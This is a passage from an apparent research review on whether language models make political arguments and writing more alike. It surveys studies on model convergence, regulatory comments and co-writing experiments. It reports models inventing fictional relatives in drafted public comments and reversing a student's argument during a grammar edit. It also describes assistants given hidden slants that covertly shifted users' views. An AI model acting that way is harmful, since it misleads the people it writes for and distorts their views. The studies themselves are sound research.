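Even under the stricter comparison, pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. This doesn't show that models are narrower than people, because *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so constantly may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most participants had used a chatbot.

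The critics also disputed the two clusters. In 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent used the river. The weaver appeared in only 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images appeared less often still. An answer could contain several metaphors, and five of the models often offered a choice of them. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all answers, but only 1.9 among answers that used a single metaphor. In the data from Jiang's team, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2 per cent. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing similarity, as it was one of the least varied of twelve topics the critics tried. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording they quote. It describes the clusters as visually prominent regions of the map, and acknowledges that unrelated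 answers are not a matched baseline.

The long tail matters because users can reach it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, such as telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. All five raised diversity as measured by embeddings. With the most effective ones, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a labelling program could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but a change that small could be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were still good. Rewording clearly reduces the most common idea's share, but it may not bring in many new ideas.

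*Artificial Hivemind* credibly shows only that models from rival vendors often share one dominant answer. Its similarity scores exaggerate how alike the other answers are, and they do not show whether people's answers would vary more.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids both problems by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each. The models named oak in 95 per cent of their answers to the tree request, while 31 per cent of American students put oak first in a similar task around 2004. Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's. The models also rarely gave many of the answers that were second most common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of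 the students, but it made up three of the models' 828 answers.

The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first. One-word answers may also exaggerate the effect, because other researchers cited by Parikh have found that post-training concentrates probability most at the start of a reply. Models' answers are also sometimes more varied than people's. When asked for a country, 66 per cent of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that some models, on some data sets, give more varied answers than the people they are meant to imitate.

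Still, the census weakens the case for getting a second opinion from another vendor. When a model did not give the most common answer, it usually gave the same second choice as other models. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup. Even when 44 models were asked for "an unusual fruit" in an earlier round, 44 per cent of the answers were durian, and three fruits made up 84 per cent. An aide who asks two chatbots for "an unusual argument" against the housing bill may well get the same one from both. However, questions about trees and metaphors are very different from requests for speeches, and only tests on political questions can show how far these results apply to arguments.

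### Why rival models converge

Vendors train on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections, such as those built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and to similar designs and training goals. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for shared favourites before post-training by having three models, from Meta, the Allen Institute and the Chinese company Alibaba, complete metaphors after a cheerful, chatbot-style opening line. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, Meta's model chose a river in 87 per cent of cases, while the other two mostly chose a thief.

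These favourites were hard to change. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model never used the sandwich comparison, and still wrote about rivers 48 per cent of the time. It adopted an implausible metaphor only when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies favourites the model already has. The test covered five topics and one small model, but if the result holds more widely, a vendor that hires raters with broader tastes will recover only part of the lost variety.

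In the census, the models' top answer was the word that people write most often in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92 per cent of the vegetables the models named. Something besides word frequency in the shared text therefore determines the top answer, and similar rating practice is one possible cause. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges chose the more structured of two answers 89.5 per cent of the time. If rival vendors rely on judges that favour the same features, their models will learn the same habits.

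The lighthouse keeper called Elias seems to be an example of this. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for 20,000 stories, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story". Just over half of the stories included a lighthouse, and 88.3 per cent contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in recent English novels, and the eleven words were rare in web text too.

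Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of the Allen Institute's model, the only one of the four with public data. The words appeared in 3 per cent of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8 per cent of those used for preference training and 11 per cent of those used in the final reward stage. In total, about 3,000 of some 79,000 post-training stories contained them. Hamilton and Mimno think all four developers probably used the same preference data, but the other three keep theirs secret. Hamilton and Mimno can't explain why so few stories had so much influence, but they suspect that training steers models towards the tamest examples. In politics, a comparable process could turn a few hundred bland speeches in the training data into the standard opening for every vendor's users.

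Developers also train models on other models' output. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Allen Institute fine-tuned one version of Olmo 3 on about 2.3 million worked answers from Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1, and used text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 for another. A model trained to imitate a rival's answers picks up some of the rival's defaults, and if those answers vary little, its own will too. Some of this training probably happens by accident, as AI-written pages accumulate on the web. Jiang and colleagues name shared data and contamination with AI-written text as possible causes of the convergence they measured, but could not test either because most vendors do not disclose their training data.

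A vendor's own choices still make a large difference to how much a model's answers vary. DeepSeek developed two of the models in Parikh's census, V3-0324 and V3.2, from the same base. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. An office that switched from V3-0324 to V3.2 could get noticeably more varied drafts from the same request.

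## Do models offer fewer arguments than people do?

People's answers to a political question differ in both the positions they take and the reasons they give. *Argument Collapse*, in which Kim and colleagues compared essays, provides the most direct evidence on whether models' answers differ as much.

The researchers took 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series that invited several people to answer one question in about 350 words. They added 448 longer replies, typically 1,150 words, from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. They left out debates whose answers depend on fast-moving news. Five models wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. The models sometimes got only the question, sometimes a request for a varied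 set of essays, and sometimes a description of one human writer to imitate.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Given only the question, all five models typically answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. A third wanted better enforcement of hand washing because it saves lives, and a fourth blamed advertisers for keeping a nineteenth-century anxiety alive. A fifth wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred, and a sixth wrote that the rigid order of suburban life is futile because grace comes from accepting mess.

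### How the comparison works

A smaller Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to its main argument and sub-arguments. It then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted the first two as matches. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. Gemini's labels agreed with each researcher's on whether a pair matched in 93 per cent of cases, and the two researchers' labels agreed with each other in 90 per cent.

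An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew the same number of arguments, m, from each group. For an argument that matches d of the other n − 1 arguments in its group, the chance that it has no match in the draw is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments in the group. Suppose two of nine writers share an argument and the other seven match nobody. In a draw of five, each of the two has a chance of 35/70, or one half, of appearing without the other. The unique rate is therefore (7 + 2 × ½) / 9, or 89 per cent. With all nine in the draw, it would be only 78 per cent.

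The table gives the results when the models saw only the question.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique sub-arguments among essays that agree, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique sub-arguments among essays that agree, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Strong stance for or against, New York Times yes-or-no debates | 76.1% | 63.4% |

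The gap in main arguments is far too large for labelling errors to explain, and people had the higher unique rate in 58 of the 61 Boston Review forums. Models might have memorised older debates, but the gap remains in the six newest forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, where the unique rate was 84.0 per cent for people and 35.6 per cent for models. This check is only partial. All six forums are later than Gemini's training data, but only one is clearly later than GPT's and only one is later than Claude's. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not disclose a cut-off date.

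To get the 3.4 per cent figure, the researchers had each model answer each New York Times question as many times as there were human writers, then picked one representative main argument per model and compared those five. The figure therefore measures how rarely rival models differ in their typical answer, but it doesn't measure variety among one model's own drafts. Suppose each of five models makes the same argument in 60 per cent of its drafts and four others in 10 per cent each. The five representative arguments would be identical, giving a unique rate of zero, but five drafts picked at random would have a unique rate of about 28 per cent. Offices get random drafts, so the arguments they receive are probably more varied than 3.4 per cent suggests. They would still have to be many times more varied to match the human essays.

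The sub-argument comparison also uses representative essays, and its New York Times figures come from only 16 debates, in which at least three people and all five models had reached the same main argument. The figures also depend on what counts as a match. If only equivalent sub-arguments count as matches, the share of unique sub-arguments rises to 94.9 per cent for people and 60.6 per cent for models, but the gap stays at about 34 percentage points.

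People's sub-arguments tended to be more concrete than models'. A person writing about coastal flooding cited Hurricane Sandy, and one writing about drug enforcement noted that drug offenders fill over half of federal prison places. A typical sub-argument from a model was that cybersecurity failures harm the public as well as the company responsible. General reasons like this are easy to reuse, even for opponents. In 26 yes-or-no debates, essays by different models on opposite sides shared 12.7 per cent of their sub-arguments, compared with 6.5 per cent for people. In a debate about doping in sport, models used the advantage of wealthy athletes and nations both to defend the ban and to attack it.

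The difference in how strongly essays took a side is less certain. One researcher checked the program's labels for 20 essays and agreed with 70 per cent of them. The models also supported the proposition more often than people did, in 56.1 per cent of essays compared with 49.7 per cent.

### Asking for variety

A user who suspects that a draft is ordinary can ask for several different ones. Kim and colleagues asked each model for as many essays as there were human writers, with positions, reasons and structure as varied as possible. The effect on main arguments depended on the model. The unique rate was 45 per cent for GPT, 53 for MiniMax, 58 for Claude, 63 for DeepSeek and 82 for Gemini, compared with 62 for people, measured in the same way.

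The models' arguments were varied, but they were often not the ones people had made. A single model covered 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human main arguments, and all five together covered 73.9 per cent. Together they produced 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 per cent of those that one person had made. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models produced the arguments about hand washing and advertising, but only one produced the argument about religious ritual, and only one produced the argument about grace and mess.

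Models from different vendors tend to miss the same arguments, so consulting several helps less than one might expect. On average, a human argument appeared in the essays of 2.45 of the five models, or 49 per cent. If each model missed arguments independently, the five together would cover 1 − 0.51⁵, or about 97 per cent, of the human arguments. They actually covered 73.9 per cent.

One model's set of varied essays covered half of the human arguments, which is more than the people covered of each other's. Since 62 per cent of people's main arguments were unique, only 38 per cent matched anything another writer in the debate had said. This comparison is rough, partly because editors try not to invite two people who will say the same thing. A second panel might match the first better than 38 per cent, but it would surely miss many arguments too. Kim and colleagues had no second panel, so their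 coverage figures can't show that a model asked for variety does worse than another group of people would.

Depending on the model, between 40 and 52 per cent of these varied main arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Some would have been useful additions. When the New York Times asked whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on tables, three of the five models generated the argument that removing them would reduce sodium intake, which none of the six writers had made. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, all five models generated proposals to restrict access and take reservations, which none of the four writers had suggested. None of the models' responses included one writer's proposal to raise entrance fees. With so few writers per debate, an argument that no writer made may still be common among the public. The parks example also shows that models can converge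 on the same additions. If every office's chatbot generates the reservations proposal, the chamber gains only one option.

A novel argument has little value if nobody would defend it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that measures of breadth should also consider whether people support the viewpoints or find them defensible. Kim and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments, so Gemini's rate of 82 per cent could reflect original thinking, odd arguments or both.

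### Telling the model who is speaking

A legislator's aide would normally tell the model whom the speech is for and what position to take. Kim and colleagues approximated this by giving the models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, but this did little to vary the models' reasons. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4 per cent of its sub-arguments were unique, and the best model reached only 22.2 per cent. When all five models wrote on behalf of the same person, 6.8 per cent were unique.

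These descriptions also brought the models only slightly closer to what the people had written. With them, each model's essays on a debate contained 44 to 47 per cent of a typical writer's sub-arguments, compared with 37 to 44 per cent without them. This matters for legislatures, where a member's position is often already settled but a speech can still add reasons for it. The result probably understates what a diligent office could get from a model, because an aide can also supply local cases, figures and letters from constituents, which a short biography doesn't contain.

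### Automatic graders and common arguments

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the programs developers use to grade answers favour common arguments. They ran six graders, including two reward models trained on human preferences, on essays from 102 debates. Every grader favoured essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays. Among the human essays, those with shared arguments won in 59 to 75 per cent of debates, depending on the grader, though the 59 per cent result could be due to chance. When a person and a model made the same main argument, both reward models scored the model's essay higher in every debate that had a winner.

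No people voted in this test, and an argument may be common because it is good. Still, vendors use reward models in post-training, and one that scores shared arguments higher would push a model towards them even if the model's developers wanted variety.

### Comments on proposed regulations

Public comments on US federal regulations can affect the law more directly than newspaper essays do. Agencies must invite comments on most regulations before finalising them, and may change the text in response. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from 2016 to 2026. In one case, a commenter on a proposed airspace restriction noted that the area would be active for less than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited its use to 36 days. Agencies took specific wording from about 11 per cent of a sample of comments linked to provisions they later changed.

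The researchers then compared people's comments on 558 proposals with lists of claims by five models. The best-known result is for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Of its claims, 60.3 per cent were procedural, for example that a provision was unclear or lacked detail on implementation, compared with 15.7 per cent of people's. Appeals to values such as fairness made up 4.5 per cent of the model's claims and 26.6 per cent of people's, and arguments from experience made up 0.8 and 5.8 per cent. The model opposed provisions outright in 5.1 per cent of its claims, and people did so in 30.4 per cent of theirs. Nearly all the rest of the model's claims were requests for modifications.

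The task accounts for some of this difference. Spangher and colleagues asked the model to predict what the public would submit, not to draft a comment for anyone. The prediction had to be a list of specific points that each referred to a numbered provision, a format that suits suggestions for rewording and leaves little room for a personal story. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5 mini for a full comment from an ordinary citizen, it invented friends and cousins who took second jobs or left town after a biodiesel plant cut its shifts. If people who draft with a model don't supply their own experience, the comment may contain a fictional one.

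Another weakness is that the researchers had not yet checked the labels that recorded the type of argument or whether a claim opposed a provision. They had checked labels from eleven steps of their analysis by hand and found 97 of 102 correct. Labeling errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap of 45 percentage points, but its exact size is uncertain.

The other four models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Meta's Llama, appear in broader comparisons. Across all five, only 18 to 30 per cent of a model's claims matched something a person had said about the same proposal. GPT-5, the most capable of them, had the lowest rate. The models' comments were also spread more evenly, covering 78 to 99 per cent of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46 per cent for people's comments. Most of the unmatched claims made a different point about a topic that people had raised. The program compared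 each claim with only the three most similar human claims, so it probably missed some matches. The match rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often one commenter's claims match another's. All five models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026.

Spangher and colleagues also told the models to write as one of seven personas, such as a trade union, a company, a law firm or an individual citizen. Combining the seven lists added 12 to 27 percentage points to the share of human claims that a model covered, but mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. Writing as a union made a model hardly more likely to raise the points that real unions had raised. The persona had a much larger effect on which side the model took. Where GPT-5 and a union had addressed the same point, GPT-5 agreed with the union 76 per cent of the time when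 writing as a government agency and 51 per cent when writing as an individual.

This fits the essay results, in which a short description of the speaker changes an essay's position more than its reasons. Spangher and colleagues think the models lack information rather than instructions. To test this, they gave the models facts from comments on other proposals. The share of GPT-5's claims that matched a person's rose from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent, but the share of people's claims that it covered fell from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent.

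The paper also reports that most of the models agreed least with trade unions. But the models didn't appear to leave unions out, since each group's share of the human claims that models matched was within a few percentage points of what chance would produce. Other commenters may disagree with unions as often as the models did, but the researchers had only six suitable pairs of human claims to check this with.

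### Which people to compare with

Both studies compare models with an unusually varied set of human arguments. Editors staging a debate have good reason to invite people who will disagree, and can choose a theologian, a doctor and a historian of advertising. A party's backbenchers are less varied, and many work from the same briefing.

Anyone can submit a regulatory comment, but Spangher and colleagues merged near-identical comments before comparing them with the models' claims. A 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many from campaigns in which thousands of people sent the same template. Merging them makes sense for listing the arguments people made, but it also removes the clearest evidence that people repeat each other without AI.

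Much of what the public says about a topic may fit on a short list. For *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), an expert wrote a short list of key points for each side of a topic without seeing the arguments that members of the public had written. The lists covered 72.5 per cent of those arguments, and adding a sixth or seventh point brought little further gain. A key point is probably broader than a main argument in Kim and colleagues' study, so the percentages aren't comparable. Arguments that matched no key point tended to be shorter and to have lower quality scores, so a rare argument is not necessarily valuable.

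In the essay data, the closest equivalent to a party is a group of writers who strongly support the same side. In the 26 yes-or-no debates, two people on the same side shared 35 to 41 per cent of their sub-arguments on average. Essays by two different models shared 60 to 66 per cent, even though the models had been asked for variety. That gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures of 65.3 and 3.4 per cent. Party members who share a briefing would probably overlap more than these invited writers did, which would narrow the gap further or even reverse it.

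A fairer test would start with a bill that a legislature debated before chatbots existed. Researchers would collect speeches by members of one party, give a model the party's briefing and each member's background, and draw one draft at random for each member. They would also set aside a second group of speeches by the same party, to see how many of the first group's arguments other people would have covered. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes similar work on other kinds of text. Majer and colleagues compared models' book reviews with equally large, held-back samples of human reviews, and a benchmark called PluralEval uses natural discussions among crowds instead of invited contributions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the results depend on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them, so neither choice of people is neutral. It recommends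 checking AI judges against people, especially on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the AI.

Much of the material for a parliamentary test already exists. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) includes 447,778 speeches from the UK Parliament, most of them from before ChatGPT, labelled by party and topic. Half are under 100 words, so a test of arguments would have to use the longer ones. The researchers also generated speeches with five small open models and kept 27,560, which they scored for fluency and party fit but not for the structure of their arguments. They measured party fit by comparing each speech with the average of that party's speeches, so a speech could score lower for raising a point that no one else in the party had made.

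## What drafting with a model does to the writer's text and views

Before a model's draft becomes a speech, somebody has to ask for it, read it and decide what to keep, and at each step a person can put back what the model left out. Several experiments compared people who wrote with a model to people who wrote without one, which gives some idea of how much of the models' sameness remains in the finished text. A few also tested whether writers come to agree with what they have drafted.

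### Essays, stories and brainstorming

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with OpenAI's GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press Tab to see five possible continuations, then accept, change or ignore them.

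Each model supplied about a third of the text and, in the typical essay, about 40 per cent of the key points. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. With its help, the average overlap between the key points of two essays on the same question rose by 8 per cent, from 0.154 to 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of distinct key points fell by between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on how similar two points had to be to count as one. GPT-3 without the extra training had no significant effect, which fits the evidence that post-training removes much of the variety in a model's output. The writers' own sentences repeated common phrases no more with a model than without one, so the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT contributed.

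Simple arithmetic suggests why the loss of variety is small for a model that supplied 40 per cent of the points. A shared model makes two essays repeat each other only where both contain something it supplied. If it supplies a share s of the points in every essay, the chance that two points picked at random, one from each of two essays, both came from the model is s². This is 16 per cent when the share is 40 per cent and 64 per cent when it is 80 per cent, so doubling the model's share quadruples the opportunities for repetition. A chamber whose members each take a few points from a chatbot should therefore lose much less variety than one where half as many members let it write everything they say.

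Experiments on other kinds of writing found similar effects. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model converged as a group, though each felt more productive. No single writer in these experiments had a reason to stop using the model, because it helped each of them individually while the loss of variety affected the group.

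Most of this evidence comes from short tasks, so Kosch and colleagues tested whether it held for published writing. They analysed 14,262 papers from a leading computing conference and found that vocabulary had become more varied since language models arrived. The papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but by 2026 shared phrasing had returned to its historical level. These findings weaken the case that language models homogenise style, but not the case that they homogenise arguments.

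One large experiment found that AI increased the variety of people's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each volunteer ranked some example ideas. In the control group, people had written all the examples, and most came from earlier volunteers in the same group. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written some of them. Groups that saw many ChatGPT ideas produced a more varied collection than the control group, though the average idea was no more creative. The effect on variety was 0.26 when the AI ideas were unlabelled and 0.31 when they were labelled, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference.

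Two differences in design probably explain this result. First, the volunteers in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study only saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones and then had to write their own, whereas Padmakumar and He's writers could insert the model's text with a keystroke. Second, Padmakumar and He compared these writers' essays with those of people writing alone, whereas each person in Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw previous people's ideas. People in that group copied one another, so their ideas grew more alike as the chain went on, and adding ChatGPT's ideas interrupted the copying.

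Backbenchers who all work from one party briefing are more like the people in that chain than like writers working alone. An aide who reads a chatbot's list of arguments alongside the briefing might therefore make the party's speeches more varied. But people listing uses for a tyre have no party line to follow, and the benefit may disappear if every aide gets the same list.

### Neutral essays and extreme ones

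InstructGPT suggested about a sentence at a time, but current chatbots can write the whole text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using them to write in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to use as they liked. Of these 55, 28 generated less than 40 per cent of their text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

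The paper's main result is that heavy use led to a "nearly 70%" increase in neutral essays. Their share was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. If 30 per cent of the essays without AI had been neutral, for example, the share among heavy users would have been about 51 per cent. In the paper's introduction, this is described as a 70 per cent change in stance from for or against to neutral, which could be misread as meaning that seven in ten writers lost their position.

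Even this figure probably overstates the model's effect, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and they would have produced more neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users took sides as often as the control group, that comparison would show an increase of about 34 per cent (0.689 × 27/55), half the headline figure. If undecided people mostly became heavy users, the light users would be less neutral than the control group, and the increase would be smaller still. The choice of essay question also matters, since "it depends" is a sensible answer to whether money brings happiness.

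The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, yet both groups were equally satisfied with their essays. The heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns as those written without AI, and relied less on personal experience and more on statistics and expert opinion. In the housing debate, the member who once ran a hostel might still oppose the bill, but without mentioning the hostel.

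A much larger British experiment found that AI made people's political positions seem more extreme. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 adults each write paragraphs about three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT also wrote a paragraph for the writer, who edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who were not told that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs. With AI, writers' positions seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry.

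The two findings may be compatible, because the models had different information. In the British experiment the model always had the writer's position, while the American participants could give it only the question. A model may tend to hedge when it has no position to argue, and may argue a position it is given more firmly than the person would have. Neither experiment tested this directly. If this explanation is right, a party's aide has more reason to expect an overconfident draft than a neutral one, because an aide normally tells the model which side to take.

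The British writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI drafts, and most edits were minor. An office that edited this lightly would pass on nearly everything its model wrote. The writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63 per cent of cases and their own in about 16 per cent. Convenience can't explain the preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves. When Röttger and colleagues asked why, about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. Yet most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme.

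The AI paragraphs also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes that readers rated. This happened partly because AI helped weak writers most. Writers who had seemed least confident gained about 18 points for confidence, while those who had seemed most confident gained fewer than 3. Some of this is a benefit, since a nervous new member might be glad to sound experienced. The ratings describe how writers come across, though, and two who seem equally confident may still give different reasons.

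In a follow-up with 769 new writers, the researchers tried to stop the exaggeration. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Generating several drafts and automatically selecting the one closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by about 55 per cent. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, probably because the selected drafts sounded less confident and less clear. Vendors therefore have little commercial reason to make the change. Politicians may have little reason to ask for it either, since AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded readers slightly more than human ones, and the advantage was largest where the AI had distorted the writer's position most.

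### Editing a finished text and drafting a new one

Many people who use AI would object that they write the text themselves and only ask for corrections. The British experiment, which varied how much of the writer's own work the model received, gives some support to this objection. The table shows how far readers' ratings of the AI version differed from their ratings of the writer's own paragraph, averaged over 20 attributes.

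| What the model received | Average change, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only a rating of agreement | 10.5 |
| Bullet points with the writer's reasons | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Giving the model a finished paragraph roughly halved the distortion, but giving it bullet points hardly helped, even though they contained the writer's own reasons. This matters for political offices, whose typical request may well be a position and a few key points. The bullet points might still preserve the variety of the arguments, which these ratings don't measure, but they preserved little of how the writer came across.

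Abdulhai and colleagues compared how students and models revise essays, using drafts that 86 university students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. Each student had received an expert's comments and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the revisions using embeddings. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

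The paper misleadingly reports that large changes occurred even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. The prompt labelled "minimal" in the appendix told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which left it free to replace every sentence. A separate prompt that asked only for grammar corrections had far smaller effects. Without the expert's comments, it moved the essays by 0.04 with Google's model and 0.05 with OpenAI's, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for the "minimal" rewrites. Adding the comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the movement on another embedding measure, which is unsurprising because the comments asked for better claims and evidence as well as better wording.

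A grammar edit can damage an argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Anthropic's model, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted the "perhaps". A careful reader would catch this, but someone who had asked only for grammar corrections might not reread the argument.

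Light editing probably reduces the variety of arguments in a legislative chamber only slightly, as long as the writer asks only for narrow changes. But asking a model to improve or rewrite a text is closer to asking it to draft one than it sounds.

### Whether writers come to agree with the draft

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether drafting with a model changes the writer's own views. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short reply in an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad.

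The assistant roughly doubled how often people argued its side. Participants still wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves. Those who finished fastest followed the assistant most, but even people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences leaned significantly towards its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, less than half the effect on the text.

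Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30 per cent did, and more than half still called it balanced and reasonable.

The experiment covered only one mild topic and didn't measure people's attitudes beforehand. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with an assistant that favoured it. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the researchers had recorded their views weeks earlier. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives a detailed account of both experiments.

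In both experiments, people's views moved towards the assistant's side by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, the views of the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

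New information alone doesn't explain the shift. Another group in the first experiment read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their attitudes moved less than those of people who saw suggestions while writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause, but that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related process, in which suggestions focused writers' attention on the AI's framing, which the writers then expressed in their own voice. Its evidence doesn't establish cause and effect, but the process would explain how people could reject every suggested word and still adopt the suggested idea.

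Warnings did not help. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people in advance that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither group's attitudes shifted less. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues showed 669 new writers notices about the ways AI could distort their text, but the notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the drafts or preferred them to their own.

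Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who classified tissue samples with an AI's help were less likely to pick up its biases if they had been warned about mistakes. In both cases people were judging somebody else's claim. People finishing a sentence have to decide whether it sounds right, which may make them less suspicious.

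All of these writing assistants had instructions to take a side, and in the 2023 experiment 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested did so. A commercial model with a milder or less consistent lean would probably move people less. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after a single writing task, so they can't show whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

### What carries over to political staff

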